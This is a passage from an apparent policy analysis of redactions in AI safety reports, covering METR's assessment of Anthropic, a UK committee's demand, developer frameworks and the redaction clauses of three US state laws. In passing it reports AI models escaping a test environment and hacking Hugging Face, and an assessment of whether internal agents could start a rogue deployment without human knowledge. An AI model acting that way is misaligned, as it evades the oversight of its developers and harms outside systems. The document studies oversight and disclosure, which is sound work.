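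Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. He may be right, since METR found the missing evidence so informative. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it, so it could be informative without being alarming. The usual advice to assume the worst about missing material also works poorly here. METR had read the material before it made its estimate, so a reader who raises the estimate because of the redactions may be counting the same evidence twice.

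The alternative is to trust METR, which said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Neither fact shows that the estimate is wrong, but both would matter less if other researchers could repeat the analysis.

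### The exchange with the committee

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic's UK and Ireland head, Pip White, to provide the complete METR report by 4 December or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

White (2026) replied on the day of the deadline, broadly accepting METR's conclusions but refusing to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White wrote that this information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. White conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

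White gave the same justification for every redaction, so the committee still cannot tell whether it fits each one equally well. METR had recorded only the aim of not accelerating other developers, but White's justification adds commercial sensitivity as a separate reason. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, had already given both reasons in a public defence of the redactions, which Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report. He too admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

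Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". Byrne also told Anthropic that its reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. No reply from Anthropic was public as of 5 December.

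In summarising the refusal, Byrne said White had argued that the material could help other developers if disclosed "publicly". In explaining the redactions, White did not include that qualification or distinguish between publishing the evidence and showing it to the committee, although refusing each requires a separate argument.

### Whether publication would make AI more dangerous

Anthropic's case against publication is partly a safety argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to "pace the frontier". If rapid progress is dangerous, a document that other companies could use to speed up is dangerous too, even if its purpose is to warn people. On this view, a redaction can protect the public as well as Anthropic's profits.

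How convincing this is depends on the information. A detailed account of bottlenecks could show a competitor which obstacles are real and which ones Anthropic has overcome, and so where to invest. An overall estimate of algorithmic progress reveals less because it doesn't include the methods behind that progress, though it might still encourage a competitor to look for them. Anthropic can judge these effects better than outsiders can, but it also benefits commercially from judging them to be large. Because White's letter gives both reasons together, outsiders can't tell whether the safety reason alone would have been enough to withhold any particular passage.

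The argument should also weaken over time. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, a measurement from October 2026 will lose its value to competitors sooner. Anthropic could commit to releasing some of the evidence after a delay, although forecasts for future models might stay sensitive for longer. White's letter does not mention delayed release.

The opposing case comes from inside METR, though it predates the assessment. Writing in a personal capacity in September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the study of how humanity might lose control of AI is too immature for an evaluator simply to certify a company as safe. The field has no settled methods for measuring the danger, and companies' claims are mostly too vague to verify. Cotra thinks the field first needs much more concrete evidence, published so that outside scientists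 can form their own opinions. They would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but not to make every difficult scientific judgment correctly.

Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about each other's safety practices to copy and test them, which legal and social obstacles make difficult in private. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain much less from fast progress, could help set standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

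The first of these benefits conflicts with Anthropic's argument because it requires competitors to learn from what a company publishes. This benefit is smaller here, since Cotra mainly has in mind practical methods for training models to behave well and for monitoring them, whereas METR assessed the speed of research. The other two benefits apply in full. Outside scientists cannot contribute much to the debate about bottlenecks without seeing the analysis, and they cannot judge how well METR handled ambiguous evidence if that evidence remains secret.

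Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to make some redactions for intellectual property, so the disagreement is about how much secrecy is tolerable. The essay's example is METR's August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The November assessment falls well short of that standard because its readers lack evidence that shaped the conclusions, which is a much bigger handicap than lacking the code.

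Anthropic's own proposals for legislation are another reason for more openness. White's letter mentions an essay Amodei had published earlier that week, which called for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A legislature could not write or enforce such a limit without an accepted way to measure the speed, and the intermediate measures that Anthropic redacted are an obvious place to start. This doesn't oblige Anthropic to publish all of them, but it does mean that lawmakers need to see more than METR's final figure.

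### Whether Parliament could read it in confidence

Most of the case against publication does not apply if the committee reads the report in private. White was concerned that the information could accelerate other AI developers. The committee does not develop AI, so this concern applies only if it publishes the material or somebody leaks it.

That risk is real, because in December 2018 a different Commons committee published internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. MPs also have legal immunity for what they say in parliamentary proceedings, so a confidentiality agreement could not reliably stop one of them from reading a passage aloud. METR is a safer reader for Anthropic, partly because it wants future access. That incentive also makes METR less independent than Byrne's committee, which has no access to lose.

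Anthropic could also worry about precedent. If it showed the full text to one legislature, it would find it harder to refuse another, and each new group of readers would make a leak more likely. Mowshowitz, who was willing to accept the redactions if the alternative was no report at all, thinks the US Congress should subpoena the full version and whatever else Anthropic knows.

These are reasons to control the disclosure rather than refuse it. Anthropic could let a few members and technical advisers read the text under supervision, without taking copies away. The members would need advisers in any case, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers found much of the material hard to interpret. METR's researchers could explain the redacted evidence in a closed session. Anthropic could also ask the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, to read the report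 and advise the committee. White praised Anthropic's work with the institute but did not offer this or any other substitute.

A private reading would let somebody other than METR check whether each redaction matches the reason given for it, and whether the evidence on bottlenecks is as reassuring or as worrying as the conclusions imply. The public would still be unable to check METR's estimate. Commons committees can formally demand papers, but the House has no effective modern penalty for refusing them, so Anthropic can largely decide whether Byrne's committee gets its confidential copy.

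## What other developers leave out of their safety reports

Byrne's committee could ask Anthropic to justify each redaction because METR had told readers roughly what was missing. Other developers give their critics less information. OpenAI's main compliance document contains no marked omissions, Meta released a flagship model without a technical report, and as of December 2025 xAI had shared no information about its models' risks.

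### OpenAI's public summary

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. OpenAI publishes this safety framework to comply with Californian law, and it is also the public summary of the framework the company keeps under the EU's code of practice. When it released the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its practices, including those that go beyond the law.

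The new framework has no redaction clause. It does not list grounds for withholding information, commit OpenAI to marking gaps or identify who decides what to leave out. That is natural in a summary, but it means readers can't tell whether OpenAI left a detail out to save space or to keep it secret.

OpenAI, for example, does not give the test scores that would suggest a model may have reached a new risk tier. It writes that it compares a model's results with "levels of performance that have been pre-determined", but it describes the tiers only in words. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for instance, if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Readers cannot work out from this which score on which test would count. In its framework, OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and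 when that justification might stop holding, but not to publishing the justification in full.

### A marked and an unmarked gap in the same dispute

In October 2025, METR (2025) described its review of OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had deliberately retrained the model for harmful uses to find out whether a malicious user could push it past the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical or cyber risk. METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent, including one that OpenAI set out clear criteria for "High".

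OpenAI replied that it reached such decisions through a holistic process. METR raised the point again after OpenAI published its paper on the experiments. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

METR's own post also omits a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, which METR removed at OpenAI's request. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI had responded to the same recommendation. In a footnote, METR says what it removed and explains that OpenAI regards the contents of drafts as confidential.

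The footnote marks a redaction, so readers know the subject of the missing passage, who wanted it removed and the reason given. They can then ask OpenAI what changed between the drafts. The thresholds were omitted without a note, and METR learned that they existed only by asking twice.

The unmarked gap is also the more serious one, because without the thresholds, readers can't tell whether the retrained model was far below "High" or just under it. Pre-registration is supposed to stop a company from changing its thresholds after seeing the results, but it only reassures people who can check what the company registered. As a compromise, METR suggested that a company show its current thresholds to the public or to external reviewers before running any test that depends on them.

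### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison that includes Google, Meta and xAI. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth zero or one point. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources used to build a company's flagship model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six.

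The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three editions. xAI and the image generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The five developers most relevant here compare as follows.

| Developer | Model | Position in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Middle group | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Middle group | −6 | Google |
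| OpenAI | o3 | Middle group | −14 | OpenAI |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Middle group (31) | −29 | Meta |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Bottom group (14) | Not scored in 2024 | Researchers |

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers rewrote the indicators in between, which explains part of the fall. The earlier rise, from 37 in 2023, is also hard to interpret because much of it came from companies putting previously unpublished information into reports they wrote for the Index. Companies that prepare their own reports also score considerably higher, so it is risky to compare xAI with Meta as if only their openness differed.

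Some omissions are obvious without any scoring. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4. Google was late with the technical report and model card (a short document describing a model and its tests) for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. xAI shared nothing about its training data, its models' risks or what it did to reduce them. No redaction marks these omissions, but they are easier to detect than the omission of OpenAI's thresholds because anyone who expects a document will notice that it is missing.

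AI companies disclose the least about training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and the models' effects on society. They are more willing to publish safety test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

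### What a score of zero leaves out

The Index counts what companies disclose and does not judge whether they had good reason to withhold the rest. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the company's answers and the researchers' verdicts. When asked for its five largest sources of public data, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that it withheld it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It scored zero, the same as if it had not answered. Anthropic gave this reason on 11 of the first 18 indicators, all of which concern training data, and scored zero on all 11.

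The researchers do accept some excuses for withholding information, but not trade secrecy, even when the secret is real. A company earns the point on payments for licensed data if it says that contracts it negotiated forbid it to disclose the payments. It can also earn the point on the working conditions of the people who produce its data by admitting that it doesn't know what those conditions are.

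There are sensible arguments for scoring this way. The researchers can't test a claim of trade secrecy from outside, and if every such claim earned a point, companies would make more of them. But the researchers can sometimes spot a possible omission that a company hasn't marked. Anthropic had described its data processing methods as "including" removing duplicates and classifying material. It got no point, partly because that word left open whether there were other methods.

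The scoring also gives equal weight to disclosing the water used in training and disclosing risk thresholds, so a company can raise its score without revealing anything about the danger its models pose.

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety. Its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* asks any company with an unpublished whistleblowing policy to "briefly explain your rationale for keeping it private". Anthropic pointed to a page on its website and said it expected to share more soon, but gave no reason. The usual grounds for withholding information are also hard to apply here, because rules about whom a worried employee may contact would be of little use to a competitor or a terrorist.

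OpenAI's answer about outside testing was vague in a different way. In the July 2025 responses published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports testers' findings "where possible and relevant", but it did not say what would make publication impossible. The survey's design may encourage such answers. Because the institute plans to publish every response, it asks companies not to send confidential information, so a company whose reason was confidential could not explain it fully.

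### How METR handled four companies' secrets

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on more than public documents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very robust.

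METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the report as a whole. This was an improvement on the gpt-oss review, because a company could withhold evidence about itself but couldn't block METR's conclusions.

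But the agreement let a company leave the project without METR telling anyone, at any time before the company approved the use of its non-public information. Readers of a report produced under this rule cannot tell whether an absent company, such as xAI, was never involved or left after seeing its private report. According to the economists, readers would normally hold a company's silence against it, but METR had agreed to hide that silence.

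METR also marked a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It states at the start of the report that, except where noted, companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions. They did remove what METR called "interesting pieces of color" supporting its main claims, and the text doesn't mark these cuts. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose every redaction in its own risk reports, which is a stricter standard than the one METR used in its independent report. Marking every cut might have helped readers identify which of the four companies an anonymised passage described, but METR could have published the total number of redactions.

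METR said that it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, to preserve its relationships with the companies. It also said that it left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment", and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editing, but the lack of comparisons makes it harder to decide which company most needs watching.

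### OpenAI's changing terms for outside assessors

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes its older terms and quotes from its contracts. Assessors needed written approval before publishing anything, and OpenAI checked drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself, so an assessor could need permission to describe its own restrictions. In one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but those covering a trade secret last as long as it remains one.

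METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed the conclusions of METR's gpt-oss post or its earlier report on GPT-5. This suggests OpenAI used its approval right lightly in those two cases, but it is weaker evidence about assessments in general, because an approval right can also keep a report from being published.

The terms OpenAI agreed this autumn are better in some respects. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it asked for and say what OpenAI declined. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*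 (2026), Apollo Research, another assessor in the programme, says its right to explain the limits of its work is essential.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may most need outside scrutiny. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal testing. If Transluce found a problem in such a model, the full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to the public. METR's terms at Anthropic were looser on this point.

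Researchers have mostly complained about access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessor organisations seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read its internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

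### Whether marking gaps is punished

Anthropic's experience suggests that being open about redactions has a downside, since both METR and Byrne's committee could question each one. OpenAI's framework has no redactions, so the company is unlikely to face such questions about it.

Still, critics also go after companies that don't mark their gaps. British lawmakers pressed Google about a late document, and OpenAI's assessor programme drew complaints within days. In both cases, outsiders could see that something was missing. Omissions are most likely to escape criticism when the document looks complete, so a company worried about its reputation has a reason to publish on time and not mark what it left out. The Index's results loosely fit this pattern. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very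 low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one.

The incentive to mark a gap can be weak. Suppose that marking it brings one unit of criticism for certain, while hiding it brings none unless somebody finds out. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the company can expect less criticism from hiding the gap unless exposure would bring more than 20 units. If an outside assessor with good access raises the chance to 50%, that threshold falls to two units. Stronger public anger at hidden omissions would also help, but at a 5% chance of discovery it would have to be about ten times as strong to have the same effect.

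Graders could also reduce the disadvantage to companies of marking what they leave out. Wan and colleagues could record a refusal with a stated reason separately from silence, without awarding a point for either. Readers could then see Anthropic's 11 claims of proprietary information and might test them, and they could tell a company that gave no answer from one that gave a poor answer.

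## The redaction clauses in the California, New York and Illinois laws

Where disclosure is voluntary, a developer can often avoid criticism by not marking what it has left out. Three American states have passed laws requiring developers to mark redactions. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that some of the Illinois duties start a year later. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

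### What developers must publish and may remove

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how they set danger thresholds, secure unreleased models and use outside assessors. With each new model, they must also publish a report, which can be a system card, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without human oversight, or a model that escapes human control.

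New York's law at first differed markedly from California's, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two. The redaction clauses in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are almost word for word the same as California's.

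| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers must publish | Framework; risk summaries with each new model | The same, but the framework must go into detail | The same (framework from 2028), plus a yearly audit report |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with federal or state law | Same | Same |
| Explanation of each redaction | Its character and justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Same | Same |
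| Developer keeps the removed text for | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Named reader of the full text | None | None | Outside auditor, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

This list of grounds is closed and narrower than the one in Anthropic's policy. A redaction must be "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests, so "other confidential business information" would not qualify unless it was also a trade secret. But the laws don't require the developer to weigh its secrets against the public's interest in knowing. Although the developer must explain its redactions, it can say less if a fuller explanation would give the secret away. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) paraphrases this as a duty to explain redactions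 "where possible", which is slightly looser than the laws' wording.

In California and New York, the developer must keep the removed text, but neither law names anyone entitled to read it. The attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties, could presumably obtain the text in an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need a reason for suspicion. In California, that reason may well come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing serious risks if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law and tell the attorney general. Illinois has a similar rule, but New York's amended law does not.

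New York could still close some of the gap by regulation. The office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the law can add reporting and publication duties, and the law specifically mentions requiring developers to submit their frameworks. The office might be able to require the unredacted versions, though the law does not explicitly provide for this.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that only just qualifies as large. The laws penalise failure to publish "a compliant document", which suggests that ten unjustified redactions in one framework might count as a single violation.

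### Secrets that belong to other companies

Developers license data, buy sets of test questions and hire outside evaluators, usually under contracts that restrict what they can reveal. Andrea Martinez argues on the website of the *American University Business Law Review* that SB 53 leaves developers trying to honour these contracts and comply with the law at the same time. A developer may breach its contract by redacting too little or the statute by redacting too much.

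The wording of the redaction clause makes a supplier's information harder to withhold. The clause protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets" and does not mention a supplier's. It also allows redactions to comply with federal or state law, but this does not cover obligations under a private contract.

Suppose a developer hires a firm to test whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, and the contract forbids the developer to reveal the firm's questions or how often its tests give the wrong result. If the questions are the firm's trade secret, the developer has a good argument for redacting them, because trade secret law itself restricts disclosing a secret received in confidence. But the error rate is probably not a trade secret if rival testing firms already know it, and then none of the five grounds for redaction clearly applies. In that case, the contract would require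 the developer to withhold a figure that it may have no legal right to redact.

Many confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that the law requires. That exception may not cover the error rate, because SB 53 requires only a summary of the assessment, and the testing firm could argue that a summary didn't need the figure. The developer's easiest option is to leave the figure out of the summary. It then has no redaction to make or explain, and readers don't learn that the figure exists.

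Developers can prevent some of these conflicts when they negotiate new contracts. A company that hires a tester now can insist on the right to publish what SB 53 requires it to disclose. Contracts signed before the law passed are harder to fix.

Where California's law "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body, the contract prevails, so a federal laboratory's secrecy clause can override the duty to publish. If the clause also forbade the developer to acknowledge the work, it would presumably override the duty to disclose the redaction too. The New York and Illinois laws have no equivalent provision.

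Martinez also points out that the right to redact covers only published documents. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months by default, and all frontier developers must report serious incidents to the office. The law gives developers no right to redact these summaries and reports. The office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff who need to see them, but a developer's supplier could still object that the developer had shown confidential material to the state.

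### Incident reports the public cannot read

California requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be brief, giving the date, the reason the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

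All three laws exempt these reports from public records requests. The California Legislature justified this by finding that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. (It did not rely on the argument that companies report more readily in confidence.)

Officials in all three states can share the reports within government, and the developer cannot veto this. In California and Illinois, they may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office may send them to any other government body and can choose whether to consider those risks.

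The public gets an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information. California must start producing these on 1 January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois by 2029. The reports, too, must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an incident description detailed enough to learn from might also identify the company. The reports may therefore contain little more than counts.

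### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. New York and Illinois have the same rules. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim isn't protected.

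The ban applies to the text that remains after redaction, and also to statements in voluntary documents, which the redaction clause does not cover. A useful test case is the sentence in Anthropic's August report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that the company might well have exceeded that factor. An attorney general who challenged the sentence would have to show that it concerned catastrophic risk or its management, and that the omitted doubt was material. Anthropic could answer that its central estimate was below two, which looks like a fairly strong defence. Showing that the removed passage was a trade secret would not be enough.

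The ban could also apply to the label on a redaction if the label misled readers about the danger. METR found that one passage Anthropic had removed for "intellectual property protection" contained no intellectual property. In a document published under SB 53, a label like that might not meet the separate duty to describe the redaction.

Smaller frontier developers are subject to part of the ban but not to the penalties, which apply only to large ones.

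### Hattingh's proposals

Hattingh criticised draft transparency bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois two weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. The drafts differed from the final laws, but both of his main criticisms apply to the clause that California, New York and Illinois enacted. First, information essential to judging a model's safety can be a genuine trade secret, which the developer may lawfully withhold. Second, developers can also withhold information whose secrecy is doubtful, because nobody routinely tests their claims.

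For the first problem, Hattingh proposes a public-interest override that would bar a developer from redacting a trade secret if disclosing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. For the second, he proposes that developers send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge the redactions. The developer could then defend them or suggest another way to convey the information before publishing a revised document. Officials can already contest secrecy claims about hazardous chemicals in roughly this way.

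None of the three states adopted either proposal. Hattingh considers the override more important, partly because developers would then know not to count on secrecy where safety is at stake, which could help a state defend stricter rules against a constitutional challenge.

An invented passage from a developer's report shows what difference the proposals would make:

> To find out how many of 1,000 dangerous biology questions a model can answer, we examine its internal activity instead of asking it the questions. This costs $40,000 rather than $2 million. On four earlier models, the method missed 30% of the questions they could answer. It found 70 that the new model can answer, and our limit is 80.

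If the method misses 30% again, the 70 questions it found mean the model can answer about 100, which is well over the limit.

Under the law as written, the developer has a strong trade secret claim for the first two sentences. A competitor could copy the method once it knew the basic idea, and the saving shows how valuable the idea is. The claim for the 30% figure is arguable, since knowledge of a method's failings can be a trade secret, but a competitor who doesn't know the method would learn little from the number. The developer redacts all three sentences anyway, writes "trade secret: test procedure and its validation" in their place and stores the original for five years. Readers see that the model scored 70 against a limit of 80 and conclude that it passed.

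The attorney general would first have to find out about the 30% figure, but could then argue that removing it was unnecessary or that the published result was misleading without it. The second argument looks stronger, because a developer that knew about the missed questions would struggle to call its summary reasonable.

With the override, the developer would have to publish the 30% figure, because the conclusion depends on it, but could keep the cost secret. The method is a harder case. Most readers need to know only that the test is indirect and how often it fails, but a specialist would want to know how it works before trusting that an error rate from four earlier models holds for a new one. Under Hattingh's procedure, the developer might offer to publish a general description and the results for each of the four models, and the attorney general would have to decide whether that was enough.

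The proposals have limits. The override applies only to trade secrets, so the developer could try again to redact the figure on public safety grounds, arguing that criminals could learn from it that the model knows more than its score suggests. A procedure limited to trade secret claims would not cover that argument. Hattingh also accepts that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include in their documents. A developer that never wrote the sentence about missed questions would have no such sentence to redact, although the ban on misleading statements would still apply. The override might also discourage companies from inventing cheaper safety tests, or at least from relying on them in published reports, if they expected to have to disclose the method.

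### SB 53's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a Carnegie Endowment group led by Scott Singer, describes the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. This checking has hardly started for redactions. Nobody appears to have published a count of the redactions in documents released under the law, so it is unclear how often developers use the clause or whether their explanations are adequate.

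OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no marked redactions and gives no test scores for its danger tiers. Omitting the scores may well be lawful in California, where a framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" its thresholds. New York's law will require developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds, so from January OpenAI may have to either say more or redact the scores and explain why.

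The best-known alleged violation concerned missing safeguards rather than a redaction. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the new model had reached that level but that OpenAI did not seem to have added the safeguards before the release. OpenAI called this a misreading. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said its safety report for the model had clarified that high cyber risk alone did not trigger the requirement.

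The accusation was possible only because both documents were public, so an outsider could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it reported doing. The ambiguity could also help OpenAI legally, since a statement based on a reasonable reading of unclear wording may qualify for the good-faith exception. But the exception doesn't cover failing to follow a framework, which is a separate violation.

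No lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws. If the office chose to examine a redacted test procedure, such staff would be well placed to judge whether it was really a trade secret.

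The law's definitions have kept more information from the state than its redaction clause is known to have. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer to evade its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, but it could have stayed silent without invoking any of the five grounds for redaction.

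OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face hack without requiring that anyone be hurt. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill in December to slow AI development and manage its risks better.

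### Whether Illinois's auditors will reach the redactions

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. California has since passed two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a system of state-recognised AI auditors, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, but neither SB 53 nor New York's law requires them.

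In principle, the Illinois audit covers redactions. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10 of the Act, which contains the redaction clause, and must describe any material departures from that section. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. An auditor who saw the invented passage above would know about the 30% figure and should object to its removal.

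The fate of that objection is less certain, because the developer controls the audit report once the auditor has signed it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions", and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may still make the redactions that the Act permits. It could therefore remove the 30% figure from the auditor's complaint for the same reason that it removed the figure from its own report. Officials would probably still learn that the auditor disputed a redaction, which would give the attorney general a reason to investigate. The Act also exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public records requests, so the Illinois General Assembly seems to have expected them to obtain one occasionally.

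An Illinois auditor will have a firmer right to see documents than METR had at Anthropic, where access depended on the company's agreement. But METR published its own reviews and could tell readers when a redaction had affected its conclusions. The Act gives auditors no right to do either and lets the developer bind them to confidentiality. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the findings.

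Hattingh doubted that private auditors with a much wider job to do would have the interest or expertise to settle ambiguous trade secret claims. The final Act requires auditors to have access to technical experts in frontier AI safety but doesn't mention trade secret law. Auditors will probably catch plainly unjustified redactions and leave arguable ones unchallenged.

Developers may also be able to follow federal rules instead of the Illinois ones, because the Act lets them comply through a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The federal law or document must require comparable incident reports and independent audits, but none of the conditions for designation covers redactions.

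The audits could do more to catch unmarked omissions. Section 10 also contains the ban on misleading statements, and the auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary to check compliance. An auditor could therefore compare a published summary with the full assessment and report that the summary was misleading, even if the developer had redacted nothing. The Act doesn't specifically require this comparison, so whether it happens will depend on how thorough the auditor chooses to be.

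## The European Union: full reports for the regulator, summaries for the public

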